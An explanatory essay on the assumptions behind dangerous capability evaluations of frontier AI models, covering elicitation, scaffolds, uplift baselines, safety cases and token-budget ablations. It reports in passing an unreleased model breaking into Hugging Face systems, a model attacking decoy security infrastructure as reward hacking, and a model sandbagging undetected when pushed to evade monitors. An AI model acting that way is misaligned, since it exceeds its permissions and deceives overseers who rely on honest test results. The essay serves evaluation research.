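# Auditing the Assumptions Behind Dangerous Capability Evaluations

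## What a dangerous capability evaluation claims

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers run these tests on their most capable models, mostly before release, and use the results to reach a conclusion about risk, called the verdict. For example, the verdict might be that a new model gives novices no serious help toward a biological weapon, or that it can break into well-defended computer systems by itself. Verdicts matter because several large developers have tied decisions about releasing, restricting or delaying a model to them.

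Most of the testing covers weapons, cyberattack and autonomous AI research, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Among weapons, biological ones get special attention because, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), they could do more damage than chemical ones, and nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Autonomous AI research means a model doing the work of the scientists and engineers who build AI. It harms no one directly, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that automating this work could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

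### How the tests work

The question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, is the least expensive format and is quick to run. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for instance, covers knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that might interest a malicious actor. Such a test measures what a model knows, but not what anyone could do with that knowledge.

Agent tasks come closer to real action by giving the model a computer, some tools and a goal, and letting it work until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To test AI research ability, the nonprofit METR built RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems on which testers compare the model's solutions with those of human experts.

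A human uplift trial measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Researchers give one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary resources such as internet search, then compare how well they do the same task. These trials are expensive, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers can run one for every model. Another drawback is that a rigorous trial gives participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone.

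Developers argue from such results to safety in several ways, each of which can fail for a different reason. A developer may show that a new model scores below an older one that it already considers safe. If it was wrong about the older model, it may be wrong about the new one too. Alternatively, experts identify a bottleneck, a step that attackers cannot manage at present, and testers check whether the model removes it. For example, if novices cannot do the laboratory work and the model cannot teach them, they cannot complete the attack. This argument works only if the experts have picked the right step, and the Forum points out that an attacker might also combine two models, each strong where the other is weak. The remaining approach is to simulate a large part of the attack from end to end. This avoids relying on a bottleneck, but a trial that finds no effect may have been too small to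 detect one.

### From threat model to decision

Every evaluation is based on a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and what stops them now. Testing the harm directly would usually be illegal or unsafe, so testers choose a proxy task, which is a safe, measurable substitute for the dangerous one. The model's performance on the proxy gives a test score. People weigh this score with other evidence to reach a verdict, then decide what to do about the model. The verdict is often about whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the developer must add safeguards or stop.

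OpenAI publicly went through this whole chain with its model Astra in the summer of 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused any internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

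OpenAI published fuller evidence on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was worried about contamination, meaning that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it also discovered and used two flaws that were not part of the test. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that took over the host machine when the browser opened a web page, and it found a way to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

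OpenAI concluded from this that Astra meets the Critical threshold. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model on September 3 after strengthening the safeguards and planning to open the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

The evidence is strong, but the verdict goes beyond it. Astra broke one browser and one operating system in the expert tests that OpenAI described, while the threshold covers many critical systems and flaws of all severities. Somebody had to judge that success on those two targets was good enough evidence of the broader capability. That judgment is probably sound, but it is not part of any benchmark score.

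The wording of a verdict also matters, because "we cannot rule out Critical" describes the limits of the testing, while "the model meets Critical" describes the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported only preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On the same day, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk. That was true two weeks later, but on August 18 it presented OpenAI's uncertain assessment as a finding.

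### "The model scored X" and "the model does not enable Y"

In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, and in November its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Neither score measures how dangerous a model is. Judging whether 27% is safe also requires knowing what the exercise leaves out, how hard the testers tried, and who would be using the model against whom. OpenAI responded to the trend by planning as though each new model could reach "High", the level below Critical, before determining whether it does.

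Showing that a model is safe takes more evidence than showing that it is dangerous. One success is enough to show that a model can escape a browser's defenses. But to show that it does not enable some harm, testers would have to cover every way of prompting it, every tool an attacker might attach and every attacker worth worrying about, for as long as the model is in use. They cannot do this, so they test a sample and assume the results hold for the rest. A low score supports a conclusion of safety only if that assumption is true.

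OpenAI partly accepts this point. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, but also holds that some tests can help rule a threshold out. A lower bound by itself rules nothing out, but both positions can hold if the test is clearly easier than the real attack and the model fails by a wider margin than better prompting or tools could plausibly close. Evaluators have to assume how wide that margin must be. Even if a model answers virology questions at expert level, a novice may not be able to use its answers in a laboratory, and OpenAI acknowledges that passing such tests does not establish that a model has reached the threshold.

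A mistaken belief about what a model cannot do may have consequences even if nobody records it as a formal conclusion. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

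### Four assumptions that recur

Published lists of evaluation assumptions run long, but four of them turn up in almost every dispute about a verdict.

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing budget or further training. If they make too little effort, they learn little about what the model can do. Safety training complicates testing because a model may refuse a question it could answer, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. Some developers therefore test versions that rarely refuse. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving results an expiry date, since outsiders often find better elicitation techniques within months of a release.

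A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same model may fail a task from memory and pass it with internet access, so a score measures the model and its scaffold together. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, refers to what "a tool-augmented model" can do.

The threat actor is the person or group that the testers assume will misuse the model, with particular skills, resources and aims. Anthropic has separate thresholds for different actors. For known chemical and biological weapons, it considers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel ones, it considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. A model could help the team but not the people with a basic background, who may lack the skill to follow its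 instructions. It could also help only the less skilled people, if the team already knows everything the model could tell it.

The uplift baseline is the set of tools people are assumed to have without the model. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The two thresholds concern different actors, so the dates are not directly comparable, but the choice of date could easily change a verdict. If a 2023 model already gave much of the help that a new one gives, the new model's uplift would look large against the 2021 baseline and small against the 2023 one.

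Models can also distort their own test results through reward hacking, which means getting credit on a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tested for this by giving models very hard hacking problems and leaving the surrounding security infrastructure open to attack as a decoy. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked the decoy in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. If a grader counts such shortcuts as solutions, the score overstates how well the model does the intended task, though the shortcut may itself reveal a dangerous skill.

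Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test, and a developer that misses it may mistake a capable model for a weak one. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could sandbag without the monitors noticing. This does not show that Astra sandbags without being pushed to, but it does mean that a low score and a clean monitoring record would be weaker evidence of low capability than they appear, at least for a model with a reason to hide its capabilities.

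Another measure, the time horizon, combines a model's results on many agent tasks into a single figure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Readers can easily mistake this figure for two hours of dependable work. It also depends on the testers' assumptions about scaffolds and scoring.

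### How companies use the verdicts

Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which California and the European Union now partly regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes Anthropic's original framework. The company defined capability levels, listed the protections each would require, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore require the company to pause this work.

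Anthropic loosened that link on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers pause while others go on, the least careful will set the pace. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, the fifth version in less than five months, so the meaning of an Anthropic verdict depends on which version the company was applying. In version 3.4, Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. That is probably more honest than a fixed pass mark, but it leaves more of the verdict to judgment.

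OpenAI's rules are in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open unprecedented routes. A model at High needs safeguards, and one at Critical also needs them during development. Fortune reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at Critical. OpenAI did pause training for two weeks, but the pause had more than one cause, since OpenAI presents it as a response to the Hugging Face breach.

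In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but no replacement seems to have appeared by early December. The *Frontier Governance Framework* exists alongside it, mainly to meet legal requirements. OpenAI is also moving toward safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It was still working on a framework for them at the end of September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

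A verdict about dangerous capabilities, whether given as a safety case or in another form, can be no better than the assumptions behind it. One possible remedy is an assumption audit, which is a systematic effort to list those assumptions, rank them, and test the ones that matter. These are chiefly the load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would change the verdict. Military planners and intelligence analysts have long used procedures of this kind, but it is unclear whether an audit would make verdicts about dangerous capabilities right more often, or at least clearer about what would make them wrong. An audit takes time and expert attention, and it might produce only a longer document and more confidence in the same mistake.

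## How a verdict depends on its assumptions

Argument alone can establish which assumptions a verdict depends on and how much the verdict would change if one of them were false, but not whether they are true. Much of this analysis began in 2024, when several groups wrote out the reasoning that developers had mostly left unstated.

### The inability argument

The simplest case for releasing a model is that it is too weak to do serious harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, called this an inability argument and gave an early full statement of it. In their version the model has to be harmless even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction. Six things must be true:

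- A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, has identified the ways the model could cause a catastrophe.
- The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those attacks.
- The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use.
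- The red team is about as good at finding attacks as the people and models it stands in for.

The model's failure on the proxy tasks is the only test result behind the verdict, and most of the rest is judgment about the test. Clymer and colleagues accepted that testers will miss things and recommended a margin of safety, in which testers show that the model fails even easier versions of the dangerous task.

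They thought the argument practical and potentially strong, but expected it to stop working as models improved. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Developers would then turn to control arguments, conceding that a model could do harm but arguing that safeguards prevent it. OpenAI has already had to do this in cybersecurity with Astra. But a control argument needs much the same assumptions, because someone has to show that the model and its users would fail to get around the safeguards.

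### Ten assumptions and a proposal to halt

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind evaluations in more detail. It separates existing models, which testers can try out, from future ones, whose abilities testers have to infer. For future models, developers look for precursor capabilities, which are lesser abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find these precursors. The table gives the three assumptions for existing models and the seven for future ones, with Barnett and Thiergart's view of whether a developer could justify each.

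| Assumption | What has to be true | Could a developer justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing: threat modeling | Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for models acting on their own |
| Existing: proxy validity | A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for models acting on their own |
| Existing: elicitation | Evaluators have drawn out what the model can do | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for models acting on their own |
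| Future: threat coverage | Evaluators have considered the routes open to the next models | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for models acting on their own |
| Future: precursor proxies | The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities | As for existing models |
| Future: necessity | Dangerous capabilities cannot appear without the precursors | Not at present |
| Future: precursor elicitation | Evaluators have drawn out the precursor capabilities | As for existing models |
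| Future: compute gap | Enough extra computing power separates precursor from danger for a test to fall in between | No |
| Future: tracking | Evaluators follow everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Future: forecasting | Evaluators can predict capabilities accurately from what they track | Not yet, for lack of a track record |

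Proxy validity requires that a model that fails the proxy would also fail at the attack. It is not enough that models with high proxy scores also tend to be dangerous. The requirement isn't met when an attacker can skip the step that the proxy represents, for example by buying a working exploit instead of having a model write one.

The compute gap can fail in at least two ways, described in a follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Developers may test so rarely that a model passes through the precursor stage between two evaluations. Or the precursor and the dangerous ability may arrive together because one improvement produced both.

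Barnett and Thiergart proposed that any regulation based on evaluations should require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Development would halt if the tests revealed unacceptable danger, or if the developer did not list its assumptions or could not justify them. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

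Combined with the right-hand column of the table, this rule can make test results irrelevant to the decision. If nobody can justify the elicitation assumption for models acting on their own, a developer must halt even if its model does badly on every dangerous task. The rule then amounts to a moratorium on high-risk systems. That could be the right policy, but it would need its own defense, including an account of what would be lost by halting. It would also need a way to decide which systems are high-risk. If evaluations decide that, the rule depends on the same tests whose assumptions nobody can justify. Outside reviewers could not solve this problem, because they also lack methods for justifying those assumptions.

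A regulator could avoid the moratorium by applying the rule only to misuse, where Barnett and Thiergart think justification may be possible, or by accepting other kinds of argument, such as control arguments. Reviewers might also accept weaker justifications, which would make the published list a formality.

Disclosure is useful even without the halt, because an assumption that nobody can justify still shows a decision-maker what the test leaves open. Barnett and Thiergart want testing to continue in such cases, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a model is safe. Their main complaint has lasted, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

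### A template, and what reviewers found in a real case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) turned the inability argument into an outline that a developer could fill in for cyber risk. The main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides that risk into conventional attacks, which evaluators can test for, and novel ones, which the developer has to watch for after release. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each consisting of a threat actor, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert finds and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure, and two sets of capture-the-flag exercises stand in for that work. The model fails the test if it raises the non-expert to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". To know which score corresponds to that tier, evaluators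 have to find out how non-experts and apprentices perform without the model.

Goemans and colleagues attach "defeaters" to the claims in their template. A defeater is a reason why a claim might fail despite its evidence. For instance, commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. The template also includes some claims of completeness without evidence. One is true by definition, since conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks. But Goemans and colleagues also assume that they have identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every main source of weak elicitation, and either assumption could be false.

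The advice to test at least the "easiest" risk models is also doubtful. It assumes that an AI model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere, but a model can help experts without helping beginners. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports tentative estimates for nine attack scenarios, which show no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weaker or stronger attackers more.

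Safety engineers object more broadly to safety cases written just before release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that such a case amounts to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none, and warn that it could become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that passing its test flights is only part of the argument.

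Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It then argued from tests that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Barrett and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the case, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* challenges the premise about stealth. A single change can pass ordinary oversight and do enormous damage without anyone hiding it, as happened in July 2024 when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems.

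This is a good counterexample to the idea that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, although it was an accident and says little about how a scheming model would behave. The reviewers' other main example is weaker. A software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, but the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm was $1 billion. They also found that DeepMind's tests only weakly support the claim that the model lacks these abilities in actual use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks DeepMind's case, relies mostly on control, because many of the doubts would defeat an argument based on inability alone.

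### When elicitation bounds the risk

Every version of the inability argument requires adequate elicitation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats elicitation as two separate problems that evaluators often address with the same techniques.

One aim of an evaluation is to establish how dangerous a model could be in the hands of a human attacker. The red team stands in for the attacker, so the result depends on whether the team has more labor and skill than the attacker would. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more of both than the lone terrorists they represent. Because techniques improve, the developer has to repeat the comparison from time to time. This helps only while the developer still controls the model, since it can't withdraw a model after someone steals the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt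 that evaluators can match a government with classified expertise.

Bounding what a model might do is harder when real use brings out behavior that the tests did not. A large red team is little help if the model holds back during testing. Fine-tuning may help, but only if the model also holds back on the training tasks, the training penalizes it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behavior.

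These assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model holds back on only one task, such as colluding with another AI system, and that task ends up in the test half, the model is never trained on it. If human demonstrators are worse at a task than the model, training the model to copy them may hide what it can do. The developer may also be unable to afford enough demonstrations.

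Redwood Research also lists causes of underperformance besides sandbagging. For example, a model might imitate how a person would answer instead of working out the best answer. The cyber template assumes that the only important causes are sandbagging and a lack of effort by the testers. Imitation isn't deliberate underperformance, and it isn't quite a lack of effort by the testers either, so it fits the template awkwardly.

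Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They found that a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in models trained to underperform on it, while demonstrations of other tasks did not. This fits Redwood Research's account, though a model that deliberately underperformed without being trained to might be harder to fix. There is also no standard elicitation method, and the UK AI Security Institute describes current methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks.

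### Errors in both directions

Weak elicitation can hide a capability and make a model look safer than it is. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says most risk evaluations are biased toward underestimating the worst case. But not every uplift estimate is biased this way, because uplift is the difference between two results and the baseline can be wrong too.

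If the comparison group has worse tools or less motivation than real attackers, it will perform worse than they would, and the measured uplift will include gains that attackers could have made without the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI. That baseline is suitable for measuring what AI as a whole adds, but not what one new model adds. An easy proxy task can also exaggerate uplift if the model raises people's scores on it but not their success at the real work.

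None of Barnett and Thiergart's ten assumptions is about the baseline, and nearly all of them are ones that, if false, could lead an evaluation to miss a danger. An auditor who used only their list would therefore tend to revise verdicts toward greater danger. A fuller audit could change a verdict in either direction, and might find that a model adds less risk than its developer reported.

### A worked example

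All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people are able to attempt a certain attack, and each has a 0.01% chance of trying in a given year. An attempt succeeds 2% of the time at baseline and 5% of the time with the model, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Then:

added risk = number of actors × chance of an attempt × (success with AI − success at baseline) × harm

= 10,000 × 0.0001 × (0.05 − 0.02) × 1,000 = 30 expected deaths a year

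The developer has set a threshold of 50 expected deaths a year and judges that the model falls below it. The table shows what happens when one assumption at a time rises by 50%, and when the baseline falls by 50%.

| Assumption changed | New value | Added deaths a year | Above 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | No |
| Number of actors | 15,000 | 45 | No |
| Chance of an attempt | 0.015% | 45 | No |
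| Success with AI | 7.5% | 55 | Yes |
| Success at baseline, higher | 3% | 20 | No |
| Success at baseline, lower | 1% | 40 | No |
| Harm | 1,500 deaths | 45 | No |

Only the change in success with AI crosses the threshold. Raising it from 5% to 7.5% widens the gap over the baseline from 3 points to 5.5, which nearly doubles the added risk. Better elicitation could easily cause a change of that size. Changing the baseline alone cannot raise the added risk above 50, because even a baseline of zero gives exactly 50. But a higher baseline can keep the added risk below the threshold even when better elicitation raises success with AI. If an audit finds that success is 7.5% with the model and 3% without it, the added risk is 45 and the original verdict stands.

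Changes of equal size are not equally plausible, though. Testers might know the success rate to within a few points but have almost no idea how many people would try. If the chance of an attempt were ten times higher, the added risk would be 300. An auditor therefore has to ask both how sensitive the result is to an assumption and how wrong the assumption could be.

Changing one assumption at a time also misses combinations. Raising both the number of actors and the chance of an attempt by half brings the added risk to 67.5, although neither change crosses the threshold alone. The formula assumes that the model does not affect how many people try. If the model itself causes the 50% rise in attempts, expected deaths are 75 with it and 20 without it, so the added risk is 55 instead of 45. The figure of 55 may be too high if the newcomers are less skilled. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*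 (2026) assumes that most of the less skilled people whom AI draws into the hardest kinds of intrusion will fail. But it also warns that with fully automated attacks, the number of human attackers could stop limiting the number of attempts.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk from lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. In the main scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus in a laboratory, and also helps attackers plan. Righetti estimated that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The results depended heavily on how assumptions were combined. Raising only these graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to attack to one in a million kept them below 33,000. Making both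 changes raised expected deaths to more than 100,000 a year. The 90% range around the 1% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, so a verdict based only on the central figure would leave out most of the uncertainty.

### How doubts add up

A verdict usually depends on several assumptions all holding. Suppose there are five, and each is 90% likely to hold. If they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

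If five assumptions each have a 0.9 probability of holding, but nobody knows how they depend on one another, the probability that all five hold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. In 100 equally likely scenarios, each assumption would fail in ten. All five would hold in 90 scenarios if they failed in the same ten, but in only 50 if no two ever failed together.

Five assumptions that each look fairly safe may have no more than a 50% chance of all being true. This is the chance that the argument works, which can differ from the chance that the verdict is true, because a badly tested model may still be harmless.

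Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this kind of calculation for one fragment of the cyber template, the claim that a developer could detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. The fragment has seven components, and 95% confidence in the whole would require about 99.3% confidence in each. Multiplying the probabilities gave them nearly the same answer as the lower bound, which adds up the doubts. They describe the lower bound as requiring independence, but it holds however the assumptions depend on one another.

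Every uncertain assumption added to the list lowers the total, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. The careless developer still relies on the missing assumptions but hasn't counted them. Comparing two totals makes sense only if the lists are about equally complete.

Shared weaknesses matter differently when an argument has a backup claim. DeepMind needed only one of its two inability claims to be true. If each were 90% likely and they were independent, at least one would be true with probability 0.99. But if the same flaw would defeat both, that probability could be as low as 0.9. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists a similar doubt about two claims in the inability branch, which rest on the same proxy-evaluation method.

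Auditors can also use this arithmetic to decide where to focus. Suppose one of the five assumptions is 60% likely to hold and the other four are each 90% likely. If they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.39. Making one of the stronger assumptions certain raises this only to 0.44, while bringing the weak one up to 90% raises it to 0.59. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose ranking doubts partly by their effect on overall confidence and partly by how much work it would take to resolve them, since the weakest assumption may be one that nobody yet knows how to check.

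## Experiments that vary elicitation, scaffolding and scoring

To find out how much a verdict depends on the test, researchers run ablations, in which they keep the model fixed, change one part of the test and compare the scores. Recent ablations have changed the token budget, the scaffold, the scoring rule and the statistical analysis, and some of these changes are large enough to move a model across a capability threshold. Bigger budgets and better scaffolds make models look more capable, while stricter scoring and more careful statistics have mostly made them look less capable.

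### Larger budgets

Testers usually stop a model once it has used a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. This cap keeps testing affordable, but a model that runs out of tokens gets the same score as one that could never have solved the task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger token caps. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's report, found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain takes more tokens than the last. A run at the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators pay this many times over because they repeat long runs across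 many tasks, but an attacker with one target could easily afford more tokens per attempt than the evaluator allowed.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a developer's threshold fell between those rates, the token cap would determine whether the model met it.

The effect is also large on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's ranges by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. AISI estimates that one range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every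 run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could.

Token caps distort time horizons in particular. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' estimated cyber time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The increase is clear, but the 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated because the longest task AISI lists for this suite takes 12 hours.

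Newer models also make better use of extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's trend line for cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A forecaster who relied on the 2.5-million-token tests would therefore predict that models will reach the next threshold later than they actually will.

Larger budgets do not help on every benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with the same scaffold throughout and ten attempts at every task. The table compares the budget that published evaluations typically allow with the budget used in this study.

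| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
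| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks already allow generous token budgets, which probably explains why more tokens added so little. HealthBench's typical budget is tiny, yet raising it more than 600-fold also made almost no difference. On AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, however, all ten models examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

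AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. If so, a low token cap is a serious flaw in a hacking test but a smaller one in a test of medical or biological advice, where the model cannot check its answers. The FrontierMath result calls for some caution because it comes from only twelve problems and the gains differed widely between models.

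### Second attempts and feedback

Many tests let a model submit only one answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission raised the success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

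Whether a test should give feedback depends on the threat model. Someone breaking into a computer finds out immediately whether an attempt has worked, so a hacking test without feedback would be unrealistically hard. But someone asking for scientific advice may not find out for weeks whether it was right, so a test that corrects the model after each answer would overstate how much the model helps.

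The scoring of these runs has a similar problem. For most of the benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. It made the most difference on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it, and made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro. Counting any correct answer suits an attacker who can recognize a right answer among several wrong ones, which a novice often can't do.

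### The same model in another scaffold

Long tasks can overflow a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Some scaffolds handle this with compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on the company's own cyber ranges when the scaffold used compaction. A tester whose scaffold lacked compaction would have underestimated the model without seeing any sign of a fault.

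The most detailed scaffold comparison uses ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle-game benchmark from ARC Prize in which a model has to work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

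OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard scaffold with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing memory. The rows show how much reasoning the testers asked for.

| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
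| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting moves the score by as much as 45 points with the standard scaffold but hardly matters with the other. A tester who studied the setting on only one scaffold would therefore misjudge how much it matters on the other. The better scaffold was also cheaper, at about $17,000 against $26,000 for the maximum setting, so an attacker would have no reason to choose the worse one.

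ARC Prize keeps the standard scaffold because giving every developer's model the same minimal interface makes the comparison fair. This is a good reason when ranking models but a poor one when trying to rule out a danger, since attackers will use whatever works best. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

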